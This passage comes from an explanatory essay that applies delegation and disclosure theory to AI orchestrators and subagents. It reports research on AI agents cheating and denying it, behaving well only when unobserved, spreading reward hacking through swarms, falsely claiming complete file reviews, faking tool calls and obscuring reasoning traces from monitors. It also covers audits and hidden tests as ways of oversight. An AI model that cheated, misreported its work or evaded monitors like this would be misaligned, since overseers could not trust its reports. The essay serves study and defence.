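With a known bias of 0.12, the loss under the best cap was only 0.0121. The shared cap of 0.85 is too tight for the mildly biased subagent and too loose for the one with a bias of 0.21. But learning each subagent's exact bias would reduce the average loss only from 0.0172 to 0.0163. Most of the loss comes from the more biased subagent, so replacing it would help far more than measuring its bias and adjusting its cap.

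Granting authority is still better than requesting advice here, even though the orchestrator doesn't know the subagent's bias. If the subagent only sends cheap talk, the most informative equilibrium gives a loss of about 0.036, which is more than the loss under full authority and about twice the loss under the cap.

Cheating rates can't go directly into these formulas, because the benchmark measures how often an agent cheats, not how much harm it does. Suppose a subagent has a bias of 0.5 (an illustrative value) in a share of launches equal to its cheating rate, and no bias in the rest.

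| Cheating rate | Loss with full authority | Best cap | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.0020 | 0.96 | 0.0013 |
| 8.0% | 0.0200 | 0.86 | 0.0114 |
| 18.6% | 0.0465 | 0.78 | 0.0243 |
| 62.8% | 0.1570 | 0.60 | 0.0632 |

At 8.0%, the average bias is only 0.04. With full authority, a subagent with a constant bias of that size would cause a loss of 0.0016, but the rare large errors raise the loss to 0.0200. At 62.8%, full authority is much worse than deciding alone, which gives a loss of 0.0833, but the subagent is still worth using with a cap.

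### Why asking the subagent doesn't help

Bergemann and colleagues prove that, under the same condition as the formula, a single common cap does at least as well as any menu of caps meant to reveal a subagent's bias, such as one cap for subagents that report a small bias and another for those that report a large one. The orchestrator would want to give the more biased subagent the tighter cap, but a subagent with a larger upward bias gains more from a loose cap, so it would report whatever bias gets it one.

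Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also suggest that models' self-reports are unreliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its cheating figures as lower-bound estimates because the automated monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases.

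Tests of ability can reveal something about bias if the two are related. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a capable model can deliberately fail a hard test, but a less capable one can't pass it. If more capable models are less biased, the orchestrator can loosen the cap for models that pass harder tests, and no model gains by hiding its ability. The orchestrator then does as well as if it had known both ability and bias from the start.

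The approach fails if bias grows with ability. Suppose *c* is the largest reserve a subagent can set up and its bias is 0.4*c* − 0.1. A subagent with *c* = 1 has a bias of 0.3 and should have a cap of 0.7. One with *c* = 0.78 has a bias of 0.21 and could safely have a cap of 0.78. The stronger subagent would therefore fail the harder test on purpose to get the looser cap, and testing would be no better than giving every subagent the same cap.

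Caps also affect which model a developer should want. In one example by Bergemann and colleagues, training can lower the average bias only by making the remaining bias less predictable. A developer who planned to grant full authority would choose an average bias of about 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.11. With the best cap, the developer would prefer an average of about 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.20, because the cap limits the harm from the worst cases.

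The cap depends only on *m*² + *s*², so a lower average bias and a lower variance are interchangeable in setting it. But lowering one reduces the loss by more when the other is already low. A subagent with a lower average bias gets more discretion, so the orchestrator gains more from knowing how the subagent will use it.

### Trusting a subagent with every decision

These results concern one kind of decision with a known structure. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when a principal should be willing to delegate any decision at all.

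Herrmann and colleagues start with an agent that has the same goals as the principal but different beliefs. They cite a theorem by Dorst and others that a principal is willing to delegate every possible decision to such an agent if and only if it totally trusts the agent. Suppose the orchestrator learned only that the subagent expects some quantity to be at least 10. The orchestrator totally trusts the subagent if it would then also expect the quantity to be at least 10, and if the same holds for every quantity and threshold.

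Their two-state example fits the backup data centre. The launch is equally likely to need the backup or not need it. The subagent estimates an 80% chance that the backup is needed when it is, and a 10% chance when it isn't. A correct choice is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. For an orchestrator deciding alone, either choice has an expected value of 0. When the launch needs the backup, the subagent calculates an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for switching it on, so it does. When the launch doesn't need it, the subagent calculates 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for leaving it off, so it leaves it off. Delegating is worth 1 because the subagent chooses correctly in both states. The subagent is never certain, but its estimate is closer to the truth than the orchestrator's 50% in both states, which is enough for total trust here.

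The condition becomes much stricter when goals can differ. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the principal should delegate every decision only if learning the agent's beliefs and goals would lead it to share the agent's preferences. Whenever the principal would then prefer one action to another, the agent must too. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and goals and that the range of possible actions is rich enough. With so many possible decisions, almost any disagreement will matter in at least one.

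Delegating only one kind of decision requires far less agreement. Suppose the subagent in the two-state example decides only about backups. The orchestrator gains *G* from a needed backup and loses 1 from an unneeded one, and the subagent values that gain at *rG*. When the launch doesn't need the backup, the subagent switches it on only if 0.1*rG* is more than 0.9, which means *G* is more than 9/*r*. That mistake makes delegation worse than deciding alone only if *G* is below 1, because above 1 an orchestrator with no information would switch the backup on anyway. So the subagent can overvalue the gain by up to nine times before delegation can do harm. By the same reasoning, it can undervalue the gain by up to four times.

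This tolerance depends on the subagent having strong evidence. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before he chooses for her, but he values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, and she doesn't know which. Alice averages 2 by always opening the box. If Bob shared her goals, letting him choose would raise her average to 2.33, but with his unknown bias it lowers her average to 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

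Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's reach, meaning the options that only the agent has. A biased subagent may be worth using because it can call a repair tool that the orchestrator lacks. But the tool may also give it more ways to do harm, so a developer who adds tools should reconsider how much authority the subagent has.

### A subagent that may be an adversary

A biased subagent still aims for a higher reserve when the launch is larger, whereas a saboteur would aim to make the reserve as wrong as possible. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), Fudenberg and Liang model an AI that is either fully aligned with its user or fully opposed, and the user can't tell which.

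In the paper's main example, a doctor knows that 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The doctor gives the AI one new fact about each patient and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. The fact splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. If the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, an aligned AI reports this, and the doctor gains 0.4 per patient on average.

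A hostile AI can report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with everything the doctor already knew. The doctor treats the larger group, although nobody in it needs treatment, and loses 0.6. The AI only gave advice, but the doctor had no way to check it, so withholding formal authority did not protect the doctor.

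The doctor can limit the damage by letting the AI's report affect fewer patients. A fact that singles out only 20% of patients reduces the possible gain and the possible loss to 0.2 each. Fudenberg and Liang call this the hedge point, between full trust and full distrust. The best choice depends on α, the weight the doctor puts on the worst case, which can represent the probability that the AI is hostile. In this example, full trust is best if α is below 1/3, hedging is best between 1/3 and 1/2, and giving the AI no information is best above 1/2. An orchestrator could similarly hedge by letting an unfamiliar subagent diagnose only a fifth of the services that might need repair.

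This standard is more pessimistic than an ordinary average over possible biases. It assumes that a hostile AI also operates in the world where its lie does the most harm, and that an aligned AI operates in the world where its information is most useful. If the new fact were unrelated to the need for treatment, 40% of the larger group would still need treatment, and the same lie would cause a loss of only 0.12 instead of 0.6. An orchestrator that can estimate how likely these worlds are should average over them. The worst-case standard is more useful when the orchestrator can't make that estimate or couldn't survive the worst outcome.

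The cap formula gives little protection against sabotage. If a hostile subagent can choose any reserve from 0 to 0.85, it can reserve nothing for large launches and 0.85 for small ones. The average loss would be about 0.49, nearly six times the loss from deciding alone. If the subagent might be hostile but otherwise has a bias of 0.03 or 0.21, as before, the orchestrator should decide alone once the chance of hostility exceeds about one in seven. A minimum reserve would also help, since the cap only prevents reserves that are too large.

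### Learning from a track record

An orchestrator will soon notice a subagent's steady bias if it later learns what each launch needed. A subagent that reserves about 0.2 too much three times in a row probably doesn't have a bias of 0.03. Occasional cheating takes longer to detect. Suppose a subagent cheats in either 0.8% or 8% of tasks, and both rates are equally likely at first. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it cheats at the higher rate is 18% after 20 clean tasks and about 2% after 50. If the orchestrator detects only half of the cheating, the chance is still 14% after 50 apparently clean tasks.

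An orchestrator can increase a subagent's authority gradually as evidence of its reliability builds up. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes acting on a weighted average of an AI's recommendation and one from an independently validated source. The AI's weight depends on its validated record and the risk, and its stated confidence alone isn't enough to raise that weight. In Dixon's simulations, a simple rule that pulls decisions towards the validated source worked best when the AI was persistently poor. A policy that planned ahead and kept revising the weight did better when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high.

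A strategic subagent can manipulate a weighted average by exaggerating. Suppose the validated forecast is 0.6, the subagent's weight is a quarter and its preferred reserve is 0.7. If it recommends 1.0, the average is exactly 0.7. This is the same exaggeration as in cheap talk, so the method suits a subagent that makes mistakes better than one that anticipates how the orchestrator will use its recommendation.

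To build a record, the orchestrator also has to try subagents it knows little about. Language models did this badly in experiments reported in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li et al., 2026). Over 50 rounds, a model assigned each arithmetic question to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. It saw each peer's record but not these rates. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, and in many of the 30 runs it was the worse one.

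A standard algorithm that gives extra credit to less-tested options usually found the better peer. In further experiments, models instructed to balance trying new peers against using proven ones often did worse than random selection, though these were not the newest models. A developer could avoid the problem by having ordinary code choose which subagent to try next.

Herrmann and colleagues also suggest learning by trial, which they note becomes less useful as the stakes rise. An orchestrator can tolerate a few bad reserves on small launches while it learns, but it can't safely use trial and error to find out whether a subagent will delete the production database.

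### Good behaviour while the stakes are low

A clean record is evidence of low bias only if a more biased subagent would have been less likely to produce it. A subagent that cheats only when nobody will check, or only when it has a lot to gain, leaves the same record on small, supervised tasks as an honest one. By Bayes' rule, even a long record of such tasks doesn't change the odds that the subagent is one rather than the other.

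Reward-seeking could have this effect even if the subagent has no long-term plan. A subagent that expects the orchestrator to score its work has a reason to do what the orchestrator wants. Højmark and colleagues warn that this reason disappears without oversight, and granting a subagent authority often means removing oversight.

A subagent's bad record is easier to interpret than a good one. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. But good behaviour on small tasks may not carry over to large ones.

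Hidden tests could make a record more informative. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 proposal by Chen and others (not the team behind *AuthorityLens*) to give an AI tasks without revealing which are real. If a misaligned AI has imperfect memory and the principal can run enough tests, the AI either eventually reveals its misalignment or behaves well to avoid detection. Subagents seem well suited to this because an orchestrator can start a new one for each test, with no memory of earlier ones. But the tests have to be convincing. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 recognised that a choice between a grader's preference and a user's was a test, then wrote the code the user preferred.

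A subagent with an honest record may still cheat when it works with different agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. The rate was 94% when the teammate's cheat had been accepted and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

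The effect carried over to a different problem with no shared record. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An orchestrator that has tested a subagent alone should therefore test it again with the teammates it will have. If it catches one subagent cheating, it should also hide that work from the others.

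## What changes when the subagent's reasoning can be checked?

Cheap talk conveys only ranges because the orchestrator can't tell an honest report from an exaggerated one. If the subagent has to back its report with traffic logs that it can't alter, it can no longer exaggerate and can only choose how much to show. Economists call this disclosure, and in their models of it a message may be vague or incomplete but can't be false.

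*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses a seller of boxed apples to show why it is hard to hide anything under these conditions. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller may stay silent about the number but can't lie. Buyers who hear nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would gain by announcing "at least three". By the same reasoning, they should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

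### How silence unravels

Suppose the launch subagent has a bias of 0.12, so its target reserve is 0.12 above the best level, θ. It can either hand over logs that prove θ or hand over nothing. At first, the orchestrator reserves 0.5 if it receives nothing. If the subagent finds that θ is 0.3, its target is 0.42. Handing over the logs would lead to a reserve of 0.3, which is 0.12 below its target, while withholding them leads to 0.5, which is 0.08 above it, so it withholds them. If θ is 0.7, it hands over the logs because 0.7 is closer than 0.5 to its target of 0.82. If θ is 0.1, it also hands them over, because 0.5 is far above its target of 0.22. It withholds the logs only when θ is between 0.26 and 0.5.

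An orchestrator that works this out should respond to silence with the average of those findings, 0.38. Subagents that found a level just under 0.5 now do better by showing their logs, so the average finding among those that stay silent falls again.

| Reserve after silence | Findings the subagent would still hide |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| 0.38 | 0.14 to 0.38 |
| 0.26 | 0.02 to 0.26 |
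| 0.14 | 0 to 0.14 |
| 0.07 | 0 to 0.07 |

The process stops only when silence leads to a reserve of 0, and by then every subagent prefers to show its logs. Vague claims don't help the subagent either, because if it proves only that θ is at least 0.4, the orchestrator should reserve 0.4.

Economists call this unravelling. The orchestrator learns θ and loses nothing, while the subagent loses *b*². Under full authority, the orchestrator bore that loss instead. With a bias of 0.12, the orchestrator's loss was 0.0352 under cheap talk and 0.0121 under the best cap. With free and complete checking, its loss is zero at any bias, so advice is the better choice.

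The orchestrator needs to know the direction of the bias but not its size. Suppose half of all subagents want 0.12 too much and half want 0.12 too little. If silence leads to a reserve of 0.5, the first group hides findings between 0.26 and 0.5, and the second hides findings between 0.5 and 0.74. The hidden findings average 0.5, so the orchestrator has no reason to change its response to silence, and the unravelling never starts. Subagents stay silent in 24% of launches, and the average loss is 0.0046, still well below the loss under a cap. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) concerns a related obstacle, in which the sender is unsure what its audience wants.

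### A subagent with nothing to show

Unravelling also depends on the orchestrator knowing that the subagent has evidence. Otherwise it can't tell a subagent that is hiding something from one that has nothing to show. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) cites Dye (1985) for the point that silence becomes ambiguous when verification is costly or sometimes unavailable.

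Suppose the logs are missing in a fifth of launches, and the subagent can't prove it. A subagent that shows no logs may then have none to show, so the orchestrator shouldn't respond with a reserve of 0. The stable response is a reserve of about 0.385. Subagents that do have logs hide them whenever the best reserve is between 0.145 and 0.385. The orchestrator's average loss is 0.0230, of which 0.0063 comes from concealment and the rest from the missing logs. If the orchestrator instead let the subagent choose any reserve up to a cap of 0.88, the average loss would be 0.0292, because a subagent with no logs would choose 0.62.

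Milgrom's full-disclosure result holds only if the decision-maker can detect any withholding. An orchestrator can often arrange this. If the system records which files a subagent opened, the orchestrator can see whether the logs existed and has reason to be suspicious if the subagent doesn't mention them.

Selective evidence is harder to catch. If a subagent draws ten traffic samples, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the highest averages 0.91. If the subagent hands over only that sample, checking the record will confirm that it is genuine. To detect the selection, the orchestrator has to know that the subagent drew ten samples.

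### What a check is worth

Grossman limits the argument to claims that people can communicate and verify at negligible cost. He contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient might need four years of medical school to appreciate. An orchestrator uses tokens and time to read a subagent's evidence, even when the evidence is genuine.

Let a check cost *c*, in the same units as the squared error, and suppose it reveals θ. The orchestrator then reserves exactly θ, so its whole loss is *c*. Under the best cap it would lose *b*² − 4*b*³/3. Checked advice is therefore better when

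*c* < *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

| Bias | Highest worthwhile cost of a check | Error in the reserve that does equal harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0015 | 0.04 |
| 0.12 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.0417 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.29 |

With a bias of 0.12, a check is worth making if its overhead is below 0.0121, the loss from a reserve that is off by 0.11. For a nearly unbiased subagent, almost any check adds more overhead than the loss it prevents. The threshold also falls when the orchestrator knows more to begin with. If it has already narrowed the best level to a range of width 0.3, the threshold at a bias of 0.12 drops to 0.0067.

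The orchestrator can reduce its average loss slightly by not checking the smallest launches. If each check adds 0.01 to the loss, it can announce that a subagent that submits no logs gets a reserve of 0.1. Subagents that find a level below 0.1 will accept this, and the others will submit their logs. The average loss falls from 0.0100 to 0.0093.

The rule assumes that the check works. If the check gives the orchestrator no information more than about 14.5% of the time, and the orchestrator reserves 0.5 in those cases, then at a bias of 0.12 a cap is better than even a check that uses no resources. Failure rates this high are realistic. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, planted defects in files and asked AI agents to review them. Even when all the evidence for a defect was in an agent's context, the agent failed to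 report it 17% of the time. Some agents that approved a faulty proof had restated the faulty step in its correct form, so they approved an argument that wasn't in the file.

Falling back on capped authority after a failed check would be safer than guessing 0.5, but it would give a subagent that prefers the cap to exposure a reason to submit evidence that nobody can follow. The orchestrator could treat unreadable evidence like silence, but it would risk penalizing an honest subagent with a difficult finding. Requiring a fixed format for evidence in advance seems better than either approach.

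### The temptation to skip checks

Checks keep reports honest only if the subagent expects them. But once reports are reliably honest, each check looks like a waste, and an orchestrator that decides case by case has a reason to skip it. This is the same commitment problem as with the cap, and a developer can fix it the same way, by having ordinary code run the check every time.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models how people come to accept AI answers without checking them. A user may reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer, audit the answer before using it, or accept it by default. Users switch between these strategies depending on their trust in the AI, the errors they see and the effort of checking. Those who care most about speed tend to end up accepting answers by default, partly because mistakes in fluent answers take longer to notice.

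Hila treats the collective version as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by skipping checks whatever the others do, but if everyone skips them, all are worse off than if everyone had checked. Suppose two orchestrators contribute to the same set of notes. Checking a contribution takes effort worth 3 to its author and gives each orchestrator, including the author, a benefit of 2. If both check, each gains 1. If only one does, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. If neither does, both get 0. Hila's analysis is about people and contains no experiment, but the incentive is the same for any two teams whose orchestrators use each other's output. Hila expects that institutions could change this incentive with audits and rules about recording where information came from.

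### Checking after the action

An orchestrator can let a subagent act and check its reasoning afterward. In Grossman's example, a diamond seller can promise to take the stone back if it proves lighter than stated. When quality is too hard to verify, as with how well a car is built, the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns, which are easy to observe.

Being able to check the subagent's reasoning favours giving it authority when the action is reversible. Suppose the subagent sets the reserve immediately, and the orchestrator checks and corrects it after a tenth of the launch period. With a bias of 0.12, the uncorrected period adds a loss of only 0.0014, on top of any loss from the check itself. If waiting for a check before the launch would add a larger loss than 0.0014, the subagent should act first.

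Later checks can also reduce the bias itself. After a launch, the developers can measure how much capacity stood idle. Suppose they add the squared error, (*y* − θ)², to the subagent's own loss. The subagent then minimizes its loss by choosing θ + *b*/2, and the orchestrator's loss falls from 0.0144 to 0.0036. The developers could audit only a random tenth of launches and give each audit ten times the weight, which leaves the expected penalty unchanged. If each audit adds 0.01 to the loss, the total loss is 0.0046, less than half the loss from checking every launch beforehand.

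Penalizing a subagent for a bad audit works only if the penalty affects its behavior. A subagent that runs only once ends before the penalty can affect it, so the developers must build the penalty into its training or describe it in its instructions. Audits also can't undo irreversible actions, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

### What a subagent can return

An orchestrator can check some forms of result more easily than others. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) distinguishes reasons that are legible (a third party can read them), contestable (they come with an account of what would overturn them) and verifiable (a third party can check them against what the agent does). The table lists forms of support from weakest to strongest.

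| What the subagent returns | What the orchestrator can check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text reasoning | Whether the argument is consistent | The facts it starts from |
| Citations | Whether the source exists and supports the claim | The subagent may have left out contrary sources |
| Tool logs recorded by the system | Which files it opened and which commands it ran | It may have misunderstood what it read |
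| Passing tests | Whether the result works in the tested cases | The tests may miss the case that matters |
| Machine-checked proof | Whether the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | The assumptions may not fit the real problem |

The order is only a rough guide, because each form supports a different kind of claim. A proof can show that a scheduling program never exceeds its memory limit, but not how many people will visit a website. For the reserve, the best available evidence would probably be the logs and a test of the subagent's method on past launches.

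Free text ranks last because a model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Lumbroso cites an experiment by Bansal and others in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and others later found the same effect with explanations from language models, but sources that readers could check, or inconsistencies they could notice, helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

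Lumbroso's remedy is to state, with each important choice, the condition that would have changed it. A subagent might report that it recommends 0.6 because traffic peaked at 40,000 requests a minute, and that it would have recommended 0.9 at 60,000. The orchestrator can test this by giving altered logs to a fresh copy of the subagent. He supports the proposal with a handful of cases, mostly from his own work, and presents them as illustrations.

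System logs are useful for checking a subagent only if the subagent can't write to them. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into agents that hacked another company's infrastructure while trying to game a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, propose a way to use explanations without trusting them. Before an agent acts, it fills in a form stating the intended tool, target, amount, risk and sources. A server compares these claims with its own records of the user's request, the policy and the proposed action. A contradiction blocks the action, and an incomplete or uncertain claim sends it to review. Even a full match gives the agent no new permissions.

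In 136 scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves, the system reached the specified decision every time and let none of 96 serious contradictions through. This shows that the program follows its specification, but not that it would stop a real attack. The system checks only whether an action matches its description and its limits. If the subagent orders a reserve of 0.7 and accurately describes it as 0.7, the system won't detect that the launch needed 0.6.

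### Whether reasoning traces support their answers

A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, could help an orchestrator in two ways. It could help the orchestrator decide whether 0.6 is the right reserve if it contains a valid argument for 0.6, even if the subagent didn't use that argument to reach its answer. It could also help the orchestrator find out whether the subagent favours large reserves, but only if the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

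The evidence on faithfulness is mixed, as the work cited in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) shows. Yanda Chen and others (2025) found traces that failed to mention important influences on the answer. Emmons and others (2025) found that models struggle to evade monitors when a task requires written reasoning, but Haskins and others (2026) found that training on documents about monitoring leads models to obscure their traces. An orchestrator that sees a bias in a trace should take it seriously, but a trace with no sign of bias is weaker evidence that the subagent is unbiased.

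Puduppully and colleagues tested validity instead. They used iGSM, a collection of computer-generated school math problems. A typical problem gives facts about the animals in a salt marsh and asks how many organs the marsh contains. The generator records which quantities each step needs, so a program can check every line of a trace. The researchers trained small models, with 124 million parameters, only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. They then tested the models on longer problems, 4,096 at each length.

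| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, just over half of the invalid traces with correct answers had no error in form or arithmetic. The program found them invalid only by comparing them with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. A reviewer that checked the arithmetic but not the quantities used would have approved them.

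The researchers also trained models on damaged traces. Scrambling the words in the first 10% of each trace's sentences made every trace invalid but hardly changed accuracy, even on the longest problems. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without a trace. So a trace can help a model reach the answer even if no one else could follow it as an argument.

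Another group of models, trained on traces from different problems, wrote irrelevant traces but still answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly. This is less surprising given that the model with no trace got 88%.

These models are tiny, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly to frontier systems. They also didn't measure faithfulness, and an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful internal reasoning. Still, the models' traces became less reliable on problems harder than those in their training data, even though that data was clean and the models had no incentive to conceal anything. An orchestrator that has found a subagent's traces valid on routine launches should test them again before relying on them for an unusual one.

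### Reports of work that nobody did

Smyth and colleagues compared agents' reports with the system's records. Each of their five tasks asked an agent to review 100 to 240 files or document packets and write a short brief. They counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file had entered the context of the agent or one of its subagents. Even by this lenient standard, across 12 models, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review or failed to disclose the gap.

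A further 1,200 runs tested the effect of delegation. Six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, did the same tasks with only one instruction changed. In half the runs they had to use subagents for substantial parts of the work, and in the other half they had to do everything themselves.

| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
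| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Subagents made the reviews more thorough, but when a gap remained, the final report was more likely to leave it out. The increase in misleading reports came from the Anthropic models. The OpenAI models' reports were already misleading in more than 90% of incomplete reviews, and with subagents, that rate stayed above 90%.

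Delegation still helped readers of these reports. Misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete. Among reports that didn't admit a gap, 48% of reviews without subagents had touched every file, compared with 69% of those with them. But the number of reports admitting a gap also fell, from 66 to 12, so an orchestrator can't rely on being told when something is missing.

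Smyth and colleagues evaluated only the lead agent's final report, so their experiment can't show whether a subagent misled the lead or the lead misled the user. They note that Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. They designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, so the rates may be lower in easier work.

In the main experiment, agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but they had told their readers that the review was incomplete.

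Checking this takes almost no effort. A short program can compare the list of files with the system's record of what the subagent opened and attach the result to the report, so the orchestrator doesn't need to ask the subagent how much it read. The comparison doesn't show whether the subagent understood the files, or even read them in full. In 17.8% of the reviews where the subagent opened every file, it read fewer than half of the lines.

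### Claims that are only partly checkable

Most reports mix facts that an orchestrator can verify with judgements that it can't. Mahmud and colleagues built a game called MixTalk to study how language models handle this mixture. A sender model is given 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and tries to persuade a receiver model of a favourable version of some of them. Half of the facts can be checked with tools, some of which are unreliable, but the receiver can make only a few checks and pays for each one. The sender pays for each claim and forfeits its reward if a reliable tool contradicts one.

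Five models played both sender and receiver, with 90 games for each pairing at each size. Good senders were often poor receivers. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the most persuasive senders but came fourth as a receiver, while Gemini 3 Flash was one of the two best receivers and the weakest sender. A model that argues well may therefore be poor at judging other models' arguments.

The worst receiver, GPT-4.1 mini, failed mainly because it spent too much on checks. In the smaller games, its estimates were about as accurate as the others', but it spent roughly three times as much as Gemini on checks, and its average score was negative. The Grok 4.1 Fast receiver's score in the larger games rose by 6.5% when Mahmud and colleagues gave it a spending limit and told it how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim.

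To isolate the effect of checking, the games between a Grok sender and a GPT-5 mini receiver were replayed under two other sets of rules. Under cheap talk, where there were no tools and the sender could claim anything, it invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about any fact the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped inventing things and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with this automatic checking and least accurate under cheap talk.

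Checkable evidence therefore helped, as Grossman and Milgrom's theory implies, but senders did not reveal all the facts. This is partly because claims have a cost in MixTalk, so a sender may omit a fact without trying to hide it. The receivers also weren't very suspicious of omissions. In the larger games, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini assumed that missing facts had close to their average values, while an extreme sceptic would have assumed much worse. The GPT-5 mini receiver was more pessimistic about omissions under cheap talk than when the truth was easiest to prove, although easy proof should make omissions more suspicious.

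These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at inferring what an omission means. A developer can avoid depending on that by requiring the subagent to fill in a list of facts, with evidence for each or a reason there is none. A blank entry is much easier for the orchestrator to notice than a fact the subagent never mentioned.

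## How do language models advise when their goal differs from the reader's?

If the launch subagent returns only a recommended reserve, the orchestrator has nothing to check. The message is cheap talk, and in equilibrium it should convey no more than a few broad ranges. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which tests this theory most directly, put eight language models in the subagent's position and collected 39,569 messages. The models revealed far more than the theory predicts.

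Each prompt gave the model the state and its bias (0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12) and asked for one short message. A neutral version stated both sides' payoffs, using the squared-error formulas from the launch example. A second version told the model to maximize its own payoff and described both sides' goals in words. A third stressed accuracy and honesty and gave only the model's own payoff formula. Every combination of model, bias and prompt used the same 200 states.

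Four of the models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The others were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. Llama broke the required format in 16.4% of its answers, so the pooled results exclude it.

### The state plus the bias

The models mostly reported the best level plus their bias. If the best level was 0.6 and the bias was 0.12, the typical message was "0.72". When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of the best level plus the bias.

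To measure how much the messages revealed, the researchers divided the states into 20 equal bins and calculated the fraction of uncertainty about the bin that a message removed. A message that removes all of it scores 1, and babbling scores 0.

| Bias | Models' messages | Most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
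| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

The messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory implies, but at a bias of 0.12 they still carried about four and a half times as much information as in equilibrium. Prompting the models to seek the highest payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference. The models behaved like the senders in Cai and Wang's experiments who think only one step ahead.

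### Coarse advice on request

Misunderstanding the game was not why the models exaggerated openly. When the researchers asked for each side's ideal action, the reasoning models answered correctly in 41 of 45 tests and the other models in 39 of 60, with Llama responsible for most of the failures.

Another version of the prompt gave the number of ranges in the most informative equilibrium. With this hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct equilibrium range in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%, and the other four models almost never did. Without the hint, no reasoning model adopted the equilibrium at any bias.

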